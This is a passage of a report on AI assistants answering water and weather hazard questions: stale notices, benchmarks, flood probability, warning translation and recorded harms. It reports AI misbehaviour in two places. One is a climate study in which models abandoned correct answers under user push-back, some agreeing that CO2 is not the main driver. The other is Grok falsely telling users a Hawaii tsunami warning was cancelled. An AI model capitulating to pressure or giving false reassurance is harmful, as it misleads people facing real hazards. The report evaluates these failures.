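The National Weather Service periodically broadcasts test messages nationwide. An early version of Fadurudeen's data contained ten tsunami cases, all of which were tests. He noticed only because one of the model's answers mentioned it. Each message has a status field that separates tests from actual alerts, but Stormwise did not check it, so it could have shown a user a test as a real tsunami warning.

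Expired warnings are trickier because they were once genuine. The wording of a saved flash flood warning doesn't change when it expires, so the assistant has to compare its end time with the current time.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Forecasters have long worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are not followed by a tornado. The false alarms in this research are official warnings, while an assistant gives a false alarm when it warns a user and no official warning has been issued.

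*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that much of the older research, including work on floods, found no such effect, but its own survey did. The researchers interviewed people within a month of severe weather and compared their answers with each county's record of false alarms. The coefficient in their statistical model was −0.020 for each percentage point of false alarms. The odds that a resident took protective action would therefore be about 18% lower in a county with a false alarm rate 10 points higher, since e^(−0.2) is about 0.82.

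Trainor and colleagues urge caution about this result. They also found that 64.8% of residents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. If people don't notice false alarms, it is unclear how the alarms could make them complacent, so something else about those counties may be responsible.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But Lim and colleagues cite Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more frequent, after accounting for the strength and number of tornadoes. The UCL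 Warning Research Centre (2023) likewise concludes that frequent false alarms weaken the response over time, and advises agencies to be open about them.

False alarms may well have a small effect, but nobody in this research tested assistants. An assistant that reports a "minor" risk on every quiet day might lose its users' trust without changing how they respond to a siren. It could do more damage by attributing an invented warning to the weather service. Still, an assistant in doubt should lean toward caution, because false reassurance during a flood can kill someone that night, while the harm from false alarms is slower and less certain.

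### When a boil-water notice begins and ends

A notice can arrive later than the problem it describes. In May 2026 two pumps failed at a treatment plant in Atlanta, and water pressure fell to the level that requires a boil-water advisory. Axios' *Council members blast delays in boil water advisory alerts* (2026) reports that the advisory was delayed while crews worked out which areas were affected. During that delay, even an assistant with a perfect feed of notices would have reported no notice. That answer would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the water was safe to drink. The city's alert system had a 6% adoption rate, so many residents had to find out some other way.

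Atlanta issued another advisory on Sunday, October 11, after trouble at a different plant. Early Monday, WSB-TV's *Boil water advisory issued for multiple areas across metro Atlanta* (2026) listed Southwest Atlanta, South Fulton, Fairburn and Union City. Later that day, officials said they expected to lift the advisory by 1 p.m. Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, 95.5 WSB's *Boil water advisory remains in effect for several metro Atlanta communities* (2026) also listed Chattahoochee Hills and Palmetto. The city lifted the advisory for Atlanta just before 4 p.m. but kept it in the other five cities, according to WSB-TV's *Boil water advisory impacting multiple metro Atlanta communities lifted* (2026).

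Every one of these reports could mislead an assistant within a day or so.

| Who asks, and when | What the assistant relies on | Likely answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmetto, Tuesday 10 a.m. | Monday's list of areas | No notice for Palmetto | False reassurance |
| Southwest Atlanta, Tuesday 2 p.m. | Monday's forecast that the notice would end by 1 p.m. | The notice has ended | False reassurance |
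| Southwest Atlanta, Tuesday 5 p.m. | Monday's list of areas | Boil your water | False alarm |
| Palmetto, Tuesday 5 p.m. | Tuesday afternoon's headline | The notice has ended | False reassurance |

Sometimes the assistant can't tell how old a report is. A stored copy of *Boil-water advisory issued for Southwest Atlanta and 3 other cities* (Williams, 2026) is dated only "3 hours ago", and its web address includes the month but not the day.

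Boil-water advisories also tend to lack the fixed end that helped models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. They last until laboratory tests clear the water, according to City of North Augusta's *Boil Water Notices*. Atlanta kept its advisory in the five cities "until further notice". If a utility deletes the notice from its website instead of announcing the end, an assistant can't tell whether the water has passed its tests or the page has broken.

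A false reassurance can do more harm than a false alarm, which makes a family boil water for an extra evening. If they are wrongly told that the water is safe, they may drink water that has not passed its tests, and use it in more ways than they realize. CDC's *Drinking Water Advisories* warns against using ice and water from a refrigerator's dispenser during any advisory. An assistant that finds a recent notice and no confirmation that it has ended should treat it as still in force.

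### Drought restrictions

Drought restrictions change over weeks or months, but pages about them can stay online for years. In 2025 Water UK, the British water industry's trade body, published a page with a section headed "What is the current situation?". It listed hosepipe bans, which restrict the use of garden hoses, at Yorkshire Water, Thames Water, Southern Water and South East Water. A 2026 page from Water UK lists nine companies, including Anglian Water and Wessex Water but not Yorkshire Water. An assistant that found the older page in autumn 2026 could wrongly tell a family in Yorkshire that a ban applied to them, and tell Anglian or Wessex customers that they had no ban.

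Training data would also mislead a model about Wessex Water. The company's hosepipe ban of August 18, 2026 was its first in half a century, according to a notice reposted by Bishops Lydeard Parish Council, so almost all of the training data about the company would suggest that it doesn't impose them.

Even the right company's current page may not be enough to establish whether a ban applies to a particular customer or when it will end. According to Thames Water's *FAQs*, its ban applies only to customers whose water it supplies, not to those who use it just for wastewater. The page gives no end date, but the company promises to lift restrictions "as soon as conditions allow".

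## How well have assistants done when tested on water questions?

The leading commercial models of 2025 correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions on a 4,000-question water engineering exam. Developers of water assistants have mostly measured other qualities, such as whether an answer stays on topic or agrees with the retrieved documents, but an answer can do both and still be wrong. A large test on climate science also found that models often give up a correct answer when the user objects to it.

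### An exam in water engineering

Hydro-SE Bench, which Hu and colleagues published in December 2025, is an exam of 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, covering nine subjects. Of these, 2,700 have only one correct option, and the other 1,300 can have several. Experts wrote or collected 1,592 of the questions. LLMs drafted the rest from passages in textbooks, standards, laws and yearbooks, and at least three experts reviewed each one.

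Ten commercial models scored between 0.74 and 0.80, and six smaller open models scored between 0.41 and 0.68. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came first with 0.796, GPT-5 fifth with 0.763 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tenth with 0.736. Chinese developers made the top four models, and the language of the exam may have helped them. All sixteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not cover the assistants people use in late 2026.

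| Subject | Average of the ten commercial models | Lead over the six small models |
|---|---|---|
| Industry standards | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Background knowledge | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Engineering safety and management | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Hydraulic structures and equipment | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Geotechnical engineering | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Hydrology and water resources | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Meteorology | 0.79 | 0.17 |
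| Hydraulics and river dynamics | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Power systems | 0.83 | 0.21 |

Two of the sample questions help to explain why larger models gained so little on standards. One describes a river basin of 2,916 km² and a flood whose flows, taken every six hours, add up to 11,475 cubic meters per second. It asks how deep a layer of water ran off the land. Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so the depth is

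11,475 × 21,600 ÷ 2,916,000,000 = 0.085 m, or 85 mm.

One question includes every number needed to answer it, and any hydrology textbook explains the method. The other asks how China's Flood Control Law classifies flood control zones, which a model can only have learned from the law or from something that quotes it.

The scores of individual models show the same pattern. On standards, the small GLM-4-32B scored 0.69, while GLM-4.5, a much larger model from the same developer, scored only 0.64. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.67 and the commercial Qwen-Plus 0.65. These gaps could be partly due to chance, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger model will learn the rules by itself. Kimi K2, which came third overall, had the best score on standards, 0.78.

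All ten commercial models did worst on applied engineering questions, such as how to manage a reservoir filling with silt or why a turbine has failed. Several did better on calculation than on basic concepts, which surprised Hu and colleagues.

In the study, two models also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. GLM-4-32B gave a rating of 5 on 81.4% of the questions, and 74.4% of those answers were right. More than 800 of the answers it rated 5 were wrong, about two-thirds of all its mistakes. Only 34.8% of the answers it rated 4 were right. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rated its confidence more accurately, but its wrong answers still had an average rating of 4.15, compared with 4.64 for its correct ones. A utility that let either model answer alone whenever its confidence rating was high would have let through most of GLM's errors and probably many of DeepSeek's.

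A multiple-choice exam is also easier than a conversation because it lists the right answer, and random guessing among four choices is correct about a quarter of the time. A resident asking about lead gives the assistant no options to choose from, and an operator may not mention the fact on which the answer depends. Hydro-SE Bench contains no live data, maps or gauge records, a limitation that Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

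### What does 0.80 on RAGAS mean?

WaterCopilot, the assistant for the Limpopo basin, scored 0.8043 on RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for assistants that retrieve documents or data. The score combines four measures, each of which relies on an LLM's judgment, so it does not mean that 80% of the answers were correct.

| Measure | How it works | WaterCopilot's average |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The LLM splits the answer into claims and counts the share that the retrieved text supports | 0.7877 |
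| Answer relevancy | The LLM writes questions that the answer would fit, and software compares them with the user's question | 0.8571 |
| Context precision | The LLM judges how much of the retrieved text is relevant | 0.8009 |
| Context recall | The LLM checks how much of a reference answer the retrieved text contains | 0.7763 |

Vickneswaran and colleagues combined the four averages with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

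4 ÷ (1/0.7877 + 1/0.8571 + 1/0.8009 + 1/0.7763) = 0.804.

A single weak score lowers a harmonic mean more than it does an ordinary average. For example, three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6. WaterCopilot's four scores are close together, so the choice of mean makes little difference here.

If a manager asks how full a reservoir is, the assistant might reply "62%", the figure in a month-old data file. The reply gets a perfect faithfulness score because the retrieved data supports it, and a high relevancy score because it addresses the question. Context recall would fall only if someone had written the reference answer from newer data. Even a true fact can lower the faithfulness score if the model adds it from its training and the retrieved text lacks it, as Vickneswaran and colleagues point out. The faithfulness average of 0.79 therefore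 means that about a fifth of the claims in a typical answer had no support in the retrieved material, but it does not show how many of them were false.

The test questions were also fairly easy. Of the 30, 21 concern documents, and some of these are as simple as which countries the basin covers. The other nine test the "real-time" data connection, but none is about current conditions. They are requests for lists of rainfall stations, monthly rainfall for 2024, or the river with the most critical warning in December 2024. No people rated the answers, which the developers list as a limitation.

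### Relevance and completeness in New Jersey

In *Relevance is not enough*, Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system for questions about water quality and had people rate its answers. The team came from the New Jersey Institute of Technology and the Newark Water Coalition, a community organization. They used surveys of affected residents and interviews with community leaders to shape the system's design.

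The system checks the retrieved text twice before it answers. First, a small LLM scores each passage from 0 to 3 for relevance to the question, and only passages scoring at least 2 go forward. The second check looks for missing evidence. Another small LLM sorts the question into one of four types, each with its own checklist: why a problem exists, which rules apply, how two things compare, or what a term means. For a question about rules, the evidence should include the regulation's name, how it works, any revisions, and what it means for the person asking. If something is missing, the system looks through the passages it had set aside and then runs a new search. It stops after two rounds.

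GPT-5.2 then lists the claims the evidence supports and what remains unknown, and rewrites both in plainer language. It can write as a "caring neighbor" or a "city hall translator".

Two annotators used a five-point scale to rate 648 answers for completeness, a measure the team had developed with community members. A complete answer gives a layperson everything needed to understand what the information means for them and makes clear what is unknown. If someone asked about a lead result, "your water has 12 µg/L" would be relevant but very incomplete. The annotators also marked answers down for unexplained jargon and overconfidence. They agreed substantially in their ratings (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65).

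| Version | Average text given to the model | Answer relevance | Completeness, scaled to 0–1 | Questions behind the completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 56,032 characters | 0.916 | 0.600 | 4 |
| Relevance check only | 2,243 characters | 0.700 | 0.751 | 84 |
| Both checks, one general checklist | 2,216 characters | 0.651 | 0.711 | 84 |
| Both checks, checklist for each type | 2,226 characters | 0.688 | 0.749 | 84 |

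The plain version had by far the highest relevance scores but the lowest completeness ratings. Across the rated answers, the automatic relevance scores explained about 1% of the variation in the human ratings (R² = 0.014), so a high relevance score was almost no help in predicting whether a person found the answer complete. One likely reason is that an answer can match the question perfectly without explaining a threshold or noting a gap.

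The apparent gain in completeness, from 0.60 to about 0.75, is much less certain because the plain version's figure is based on four answers. If the annotators had rated three of those four one point higher, the gap would have almost disappeared. Nakarmi and colleagues found no significant difference in completeness between the versions (p = 0.38), and they include the baseline figure only for reference. The large reduction in text is well supported, since it comes from 89 questions that all four versions answered. Using less text makes answers cheaper and faster, which is a good reason to filter passages even if the answers get no better.

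The second check filled most of the gaps it found, but the answers were not noticeably more complete. It used a checklist for each type of question and flagged 87 gaps, 26 of which remained after the second search. It filled 86.4% of the gaps for questions about rules but only 56.8% for questions about causes. Nakarmi and colleagues suggest that most of their questions were too direct to benefit, and that the check might make a difference for ambiguous ones.

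The questions are another weakness. The team started with frequently asked questions from residents and public health bodies, then had GPT-5.2 expand the set to 500 while playing a worried layperson. The team drew 160 of these for the comparison. GPT-5.2 wrote many of the questions and all of the answers. People's own questions, such as those typed into Arizona's Waterbot, tend to be shorter and vaguer.

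A high rating for completeness also doesn't show that an answer is accurate. An answer could explain the wrong limit in plain language, mention some real uncertainties and still be rated highly. The study doesn't report what share of answers were correct.

Without special training, an LLM judge's completeness scores correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.41), which is a reason to be wary of tests graded only by an LLM. A small model trained on some of the human ratings reached 0.73. These correlations don't apply directly to WaterCopilot's RAGAS scores, which measure different qualities, but nobody has checked those scores against human ratings.

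The "caring neighbor" style raised readability from 36 to about 51, on a scale where higher scores mean easier reading, while completeness stayed about the same. An assistant can therefore become much easier to read, and perhaps more persuasive, without becoming more informative.

### Claims at second hand

Vickneswaran and colleagues repeat impressive figures for other water assistants, including an overall accuracy of more than 89% for the BlueGAP AI Hub, a group of conversational agents for water quality and nitrogen pollution in the United States. They attribute this figure to a paper on the system's development but do not report how many questions were in the test, who graded the answers or what counted as correct. Without those details, the figure can't be compared with GPT-5's 76% on Hydro-SE Bench, because a test of common questions about fertilizer runoff could be far easier than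 an engineering exam.

The claim for FLAI, a system for communicating flood risk, is even harder to use. Vickneswaran and colleagues report that FLAI reduces factual inconsistency by over 75% compared with general-purpose models, but the summary doesn't give the rate for those models. If they contradicted the facts in 40% of answers, FLAI would still do so in up to 10%, whereas a starting rate of 4% would put FLAI at 1% or less. The reference for the claim is a technical report on ResearchGate, where researchers post their own papers. It lists the first author as "A. Researcher", which looks like a placeholder. The 75% figure should not appear in a utility's business case until someone can point to a real author and a described experiment.

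WaterGPT, a small Chinese-English model from 2024 trained on hydrology texts, is now mainly of historical interest. It scored 33.04% on a test of more than 10,000 questions, 12.33 percentage points above GPT-4, but scored eight points below GPT-4 on a general exam. A year later, general models with no such training scored 74% to 80% on Hydro-SE Bench. That is a different exam from WaterGPT's, so the scores don't measure progress, but they do weaken the case for a small model trained specially for water.

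### Correct answers that do not survive an objection

Most residents who ask an AI about water will use a general-purpose assistant, and a test on the related subject of climate helps show how those assistants behave in longer conversations. UNESCO and University College London (UCL) presented a study of up to 33 leading models at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the study used nine datasets on climate and the environment and 656 questions on climate policy.

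Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the best models correctly answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions on basic science, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

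The researchers then challenged answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models ended up agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Of the answers that changed, about 80% did so at the first sign of disagreement. If accuracy fell by about 33 points, the first objection overturned roughly a quarter of all answers. The 80% figure is easy to misread as a share of all answers, and UNESCO's lead author comes close to describing it that way in an interview that Global Issues quotes. Even a quarter is alarming, because "I don't think that's right" contains no evidence.

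Many answers about water may draw this kind of objection. If the assistant says that boiling does not remove lead and a resident replies, "My neighbor says it does", the assistant should keep its answer. But if it reports no boil-water notice and the resident replies, "There's a card from the utility on my door", the resident may well have newer information, and the assistant should change its answer. A model that never changes its answer would be as dangerous here as one that always does. The climate test covered only settled facts, so it can't show whether models distinguish an unsupported objection from a relevant new fact.

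The models' accuracy also varied by language. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports a comparison of five of the models across 13 languages. They averaged 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili (21.7%) was nearly twice that in English (11.4%). A utility that tests its assistant only in English may therefore overestimate its accuracy in the other languages its customers speak. WaterCopilot accepts questions in English, Portuguese and French. Its developers warn that accuracy may vary by language, but they published only one set of scores.

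Textbook questions about climate science are easier in one respect, because the right answer is the same everywhere and appears many times in the training text. Questions about a local water supply are harder for AI search summaries, because the system has to find the right page and check its date. The search test by Walters and colleagues included no water notices, so its error rates may not apply to them.

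### Local answers for real residents

None of these tests measures whether a resident gets the correct answer for their own address on the day they ask. Hydro-SE Bench's questions have definite answers, but those answers are the same for everyone. WaterCopilot's questions are about a real basin, but none is about current conditions, and an LLM graded the replies. The New Jersey study used human raters, but they judged completeness. The replay of real weather alerts came closer because it compared each reply with the alerts in force at the time, but it did not cover tap water.

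A proper test would use questions exactly as residents typed them, including the vague ones, and attach an address and a time to each. Testers would have to establish the right answer from the official record at that time, which is difficult because the answer can change within hours. During Atlanta's advisory in October 2026, "Do I need to boil my water?" had the same answer in Palmetto and Southwest Atlanta on Tuesday morning but opposite answers by 5 p.m. Testers would need to save the notices and maps as they changed, and someone who knows the local system would have to grade the replies. The grading would also have to give credit for asking for the address or handing the question over to the utility, since that would often be the best reply.

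A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge an assistant. Suppose residents ask it 1,000 times whether their water is safe, and 20 of those questions come from streets under a boil-water notice. An assistant that always says there is no notice will be right 98% of the time, but it will falsely reassure everyone who needed the warning. Evaluators therefore need to report the results for those 20 questions separately. A utility also needs to work out statistically how many such cases to collect before launch.

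## Can an assistant explain flood probability and uncertainty?

The question of whether a house will flood before its mortgage ends can only be answered with a probability, unlike the question of whether a boil-water notice is in force. A good assistant can explain how flood probabilities work and do the arithmetic, because textbooks and official websites cover both. It is much harder to find the right probability for one address and to explain how uncertain that probability is.

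### What a "100-year flood" is

The annual exceedance probability of a flood is the chance that a flood of that size or larger will happen in any one year. The return period is one divided by that probability, so a flood with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years. Hydrologists estimate both figures from the highest flow in each year of a river gauge's record, and they need at least ten years of data, according to the US Geological Survey's page *100 year flood*.

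A flood's return period is only a long-run average. In 98 years of records on the Embarras River in Illinois, "10-year floods" came between 4 and 28 years apart (USGS, *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*).

To find the chance of at least one 100-year flood during a 30-year mortgage, start with the chance of having none. For a single year that is 0.99. If each year is independent and the 1% never changes, the chance of having none in 30 years is 0.99^30, or 0.74. The chance of at least one is therefore

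1 − 0.99^30 = 0.26, or 26%.

| Return period | Chance each year | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 96% |
| 25 years | 4% | 71% |
| 50 years | 2% | 45% |
| 100 years | 1% | 26% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 6% |

Even over a full century, the chance of a 100-year flood is 63%, not 100%.

### Common misreadings

The chance of a 100-year flood is 1% every year, even the year after one has occurred, though many people think another can't come so soon. The US Geological Survey runs more than 7,500 gauges, so about 75 of them should record a 100-year flood in an average year. Over four years, about three gauges should record one for the second year running.

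A property outside a mapped flood zone can still flood, and treating it as safe is another misreading. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the edge of its high-hazard zone where the yearly chance of flooding is 1%, so a house just outside that line has almost the same chance of flooding as one just inside it. FEMA's *Flood Zones* describes the hazard as moderate between the 1% and 0.2% lines and "minimal" beyond the 0.2% line.

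People inside the flood zone can underestimate their risk. FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* defines the zone by a yearly chance of flooding of 1% "or greater", so the 26% chance over 30 years applies only at its edge. A house in the same zone that is low enough for a 10-year flood to reach has a 96% chance of flooding over those 30 years. An assistant that tells everyone in the zone "26%" gives many of them a figure that is far too low.

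A 100-year storm doesn't always cause a 100-year flood. Dry soil may absorb much of the rain, or the storm may miss most of the area that drains into the river. The size of the 100-year flood can also change when hydrologists add new data or someone builds a dam upstream.

An assistant can also use a probability for the wrong period. If someone asks during a downpour whether the river will flood tonight, the yearly 1% is almost irrelevant, and the assistant needs the current forecast. Verbal descriptions of probability also depend on the period. An assistant could reasonably call a 1% chance this year "very unlikely" and a 26% chance over 30 years "unlikely", but a home buyer who hears only the first might turn down insurance.

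### Why one address is hard

An assistant with access to FEMA's maps may be unable to tell a resident how likely their house is to flood. Cooper, Sharma and colleagues (2022) reported in *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information* that the maps covered only 33% of US rivers and streams and that many were out of date. If an address has no flood zone on the map, the assistant needs to check whether FEMA ever studied the nearby stream.

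The maps, which cover rivers and coastal storm surges, also leave out surface water. It collects when rain falls faster than the ground and drains can take it, so even a house on a hill can flood.

Flood Factor, a private risk score shown on property websites such as Realtor.com, includes several kinds of flooding and some effects of climate change. It covers individual properties across the country, but a national model can miss local details. In 2022 it included known flood defenses such as levees, but not whether they would work as designed in a future climate. Cooper and colleagues note that comparisons found much higher risks in Flood Factor than in FEMA's estimates. The two count different floods, so this gap doesn't show that either is wrong. An assistant should report both and explain the difference rather than average them, since an average would describe neither set of floods. Owners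 with federally backed mortgages must have flood insurance if FEMA's map puts the property in a high-risk zone, whatever its Flood Factor score.

Whether a house floods depends as much on its floor height as on the water level. One house may stay dry while its neighbor floods because its floor is three feet higher, and most maps don't record floor heights. Software can estimate them, but a system described in *NORA* (2026) produced no estimates for houses on stilts in FEMA's coastal V zones, where floor height matters a great deal.

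Even the water level of a 1% flood is uncertain. At one gauge on the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS estimate has a 90% range of 20.6 to 22.85 feet. If a nearby house would start to flood at 22 feet, its yearly chance of flooding is close to 1%, but nobody can say for sure whether it is above or below. A flood map still has to show the house as either inside or outside the 1% flood zone.

### Putting a forecast into words

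*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine LLMs choose words for probabilities. It used 100 made-up forecasts, each a list of 100 probability estimates such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The estimates in each list centered on the likelihood of the event, which was between 5% and 95%. The more tightly they clustered, the more certain the forecast was.

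The model had to describe each numerical forecast with one of seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". In one of the six scenarios, the forecasts were of the chance of catastrophic floods in a region next year. The others included cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations.

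The calibration score measured whether a model used its terms in the right order. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts to which the model gave different terms. For likelihood, a pair earned one point if the stronger term went to the higher probability, half a point if the probabilities were equal, and nothing if the order was reversed. They divided the points by the number of pairs to get a score between 0 and 1. A model whose terms were unrelated to the probabilities would average about 0.5. They then lowered the score of any model that left some terms unused, so a model that used only three of the seven, in perfect order, would score log 3 ÷ log 7 = 0.56.

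| Model | Likelihood | Uncertainty | Uncertainty, rescored by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. Its terms also closely matched experts' published probability ranges, with an average error of 8 percentage points. On uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40 on the original measure, and Gemma3-4B scored lowest at 0.07. GPT-5.4 gave identical answers to repeated prompts, so randomness can't explain its low score.

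The models mostly described uncertainty with middling terms such as "somewhat certain", no matter how tightly the estimates clustered. Giving them the center of the estimates and the measure of certainty directly did not help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics. They suggest that the models may have learned from people who describe uncertainty badly, and that LLMs tend to use noncommittal language.

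Part of the gap comes from how the test defined certainty. It used a hypothetical sample size, but the spread of the estimates also depends on their center. Estimates centered on 5% with a sample size of 50 have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, while those centered on 45% with a sample size of 150 have one of about 4 points. A model that judged certainty by spread would reasonably rate the first forecast as more certain and lose points. Rescoring by variance, which measures spread, raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57.

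The scoring also penalized models harshly for unused terms. A model was marked down for never using "completely uncertain", although the term fitted none of the 100 forecasts. Even the most uncertain forecast had a standard deviation of only about 7 points. The models are probably worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood, but by less than the original scores suggest.

The study used no real rivers or forecasts, and only one of its six scenarios involved a flood. Most of the models were small, and all had to pick from a list, whereas an assistant can explain a forecast at length and include the numbers. The likelihood result probably applies fairly well to floods, so a strong model given a 70% chance of flooding is likely to choose a suitable word for it. The uncertainty result is a reason to give the range itself. On the Big Piney River, "between 20.6 and 22.85 feet" is much more useful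 than "somewhat certain".

A hedge in an assistant's reply can also reflect uncertainty about whether the reply is correct. "The river may flood" could mean that the forecast gives a 40% chance of flooding, or that the model may have recalled the forecast incorrectly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models were asked to hedge, their hedges did not match their actual uncertainty, though extra training helped. A reply that cites the forecast and gives its percentage avoids this confusion.

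### Giving the model a few forecast values

Software can work out a few key values from forecast data and leave only the wording to the LLM, instead of giving it the large dataset. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes this for severe-storm outlooks, using three values. The first is how plausible each risk category is, from 0 to 1. The second, called ignorance, is one minus the highest of those scores. The third is how far the leading category is ahead of the next highest.

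Suppose "moderate" risk has a plausibility of 0.75 and the next most plausible category has 0.20. Ignorance is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the lead is 1 − 0.20/0.75 = 0.73. From these values, an LLM could write that moderate risk is clearly the best-supported outcome, but that the forecasting system's guidance is somewhat uncertain. For a river, the values might be the chance of reaching flood stage, the expected peak and the range around it.

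The evidence for this approach is thin. Lawson reports a large drop in hallucination in preliminary work but gives no figures, and the work did not cover floods.

In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) studied a related task. They trained a small model to turn a structured weather forecast into the kind of technical discussion that National Weather Service forecasters publish. Its score for sticking to the input rose from 0.881 to 0.940 on 1,033 test cases. But the score is lenient, because a text gets full marks for temperature if any number in it is within 3°F of the input. A text that mentions many temperatures can therefore pass by luck. No forecasters rated the texts, and the score did not measure how well the texts expressed probability.

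Giving a model structured values may well stop it from inventing a river level, but won't necessarily improve its choice of words. The models in the study by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues were given structured summaries of this kind and did no better. It may be safer for ordinary software to pick the term from an agreed scale and for the LLM to explain it.

### Translating warnings

A well-worded warning is little use to someone who can't read it. About 26 million people in the United States have a limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report from GAO, the congressional audit office. The National Weather Service uses AI to translate forecasts and warnings that its staff have already issued in English, a narrower task than drafting emergency alerts.

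Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, give an insider account of the program. The agency and LILT, a translation company, began with a nine-month pilot on hurricane products in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The model drafted a Spanish translation, bilingual forecasters corrected it, and the system stored the approved sentences for reuse. By 2023, translating a public hurricane advisory took five to seven minutes, down from 45 minutes to an hour.

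The model's word prediction accuracy, which measures how closely its suggestions match the forecasters' edits, rose from an estimated 65% to 99%. That figure comes from hurricane texts that people reviewed, and it doesn't measure how serious the remaining errors were. Urgent warnings can go through the system without human review, and LILT doesn't calculate the score for those translations. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues give no error rate for flood warnings.

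The agency therefore checks translations by back-translation. A separate model, without the weather training, translates the text back into English, and software compares the result with the original. By 2026 every translation went through this check automatically, according to a poster by Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026).

The scores still need human review, as one example shows. The system's Spanish translation of "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to a human translator's, but when translated back into English it became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". The French version differed from the human one and became "Tropical weather forecast". On COMET, a measure of similarity in meaning, the French scored 0.942 and the Spanish only 0.723. The Spanish scored lower because its translation back into English was awkward, while the change from "outlook" to "forecast"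 barely affected the French score. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose the phrase to illustrate the measures, and very short texts are hard to score, so the example doesn't show how well the system performs overall.

Human research also revealed problems that a score might not show. San Juan's forecasters had always used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognize the word, so the agency switched to "tormenta eléctrica".

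During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correctly translated Spanish post back into English and turned "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness". A general-purpose assistant that translates a flood warning for a resident could introduce similar errors. The agency's own translations carry a disclaimer that they may contain errors and that the English text is always the authorized version, but this does little to help someone who can't read English.

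The service is also incomplete. In April 2025 the agency paused its automated translations because its contract with LILT had lapsed (Eos, *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice*, 2025). By December 2025 it offered translations in five languages, but only about a quarter of its forecast offices took part. GAO found that the project had no documented, measurable performance goals and recommended that the agency set them.

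## What harm has been recorded, and how far do people rely on the answers?

None of the best-documented wrong answers about water and weather hazards is known to have led to an injury, though two swimmers in Wales came close to being hurt. In the other cases, assistants spread false information, and it is mostly unclear what people did with it.

A wrong answer can cause an injury or a near miss, or leave someone with a false belief that they never act on. It can also damage public trust in an official body, even if nobody believes the answer.

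| Case | Wrong information | Who is known to have acted on it | Most serious harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, July 2025 | A tsunami warning had ended | Nobody | False belief |
| Sully Island, Wales | Low tide was at 9:30 a.m. | Two swimmers | Near miss |
| Alabama, October 2026 | Where a hurricane's strongest winds might strike | An emergency manager, who published it | False belief |
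| New York City, 2023–2026 | Businesses could do things that the law forbids | Nobody | Loss of trust |

### The Pacific tsunami

On July 29, 2025, at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. By 2:43 p.m. the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaii, with waves of 3 to 10 feet expected in exposed harbors, according to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii.

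That evening, people on the social media site X asked Grok, the site's built-in assistant, about the warning. Grok replied that the center had canceled it at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. The center did not downgrade the warning to an advisory until after 10:30 p.m., and the waves reached the islands hours after the supposed cancellation. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *ALL CLEAR* (2025), dated July 30, announced that the threat had passed.

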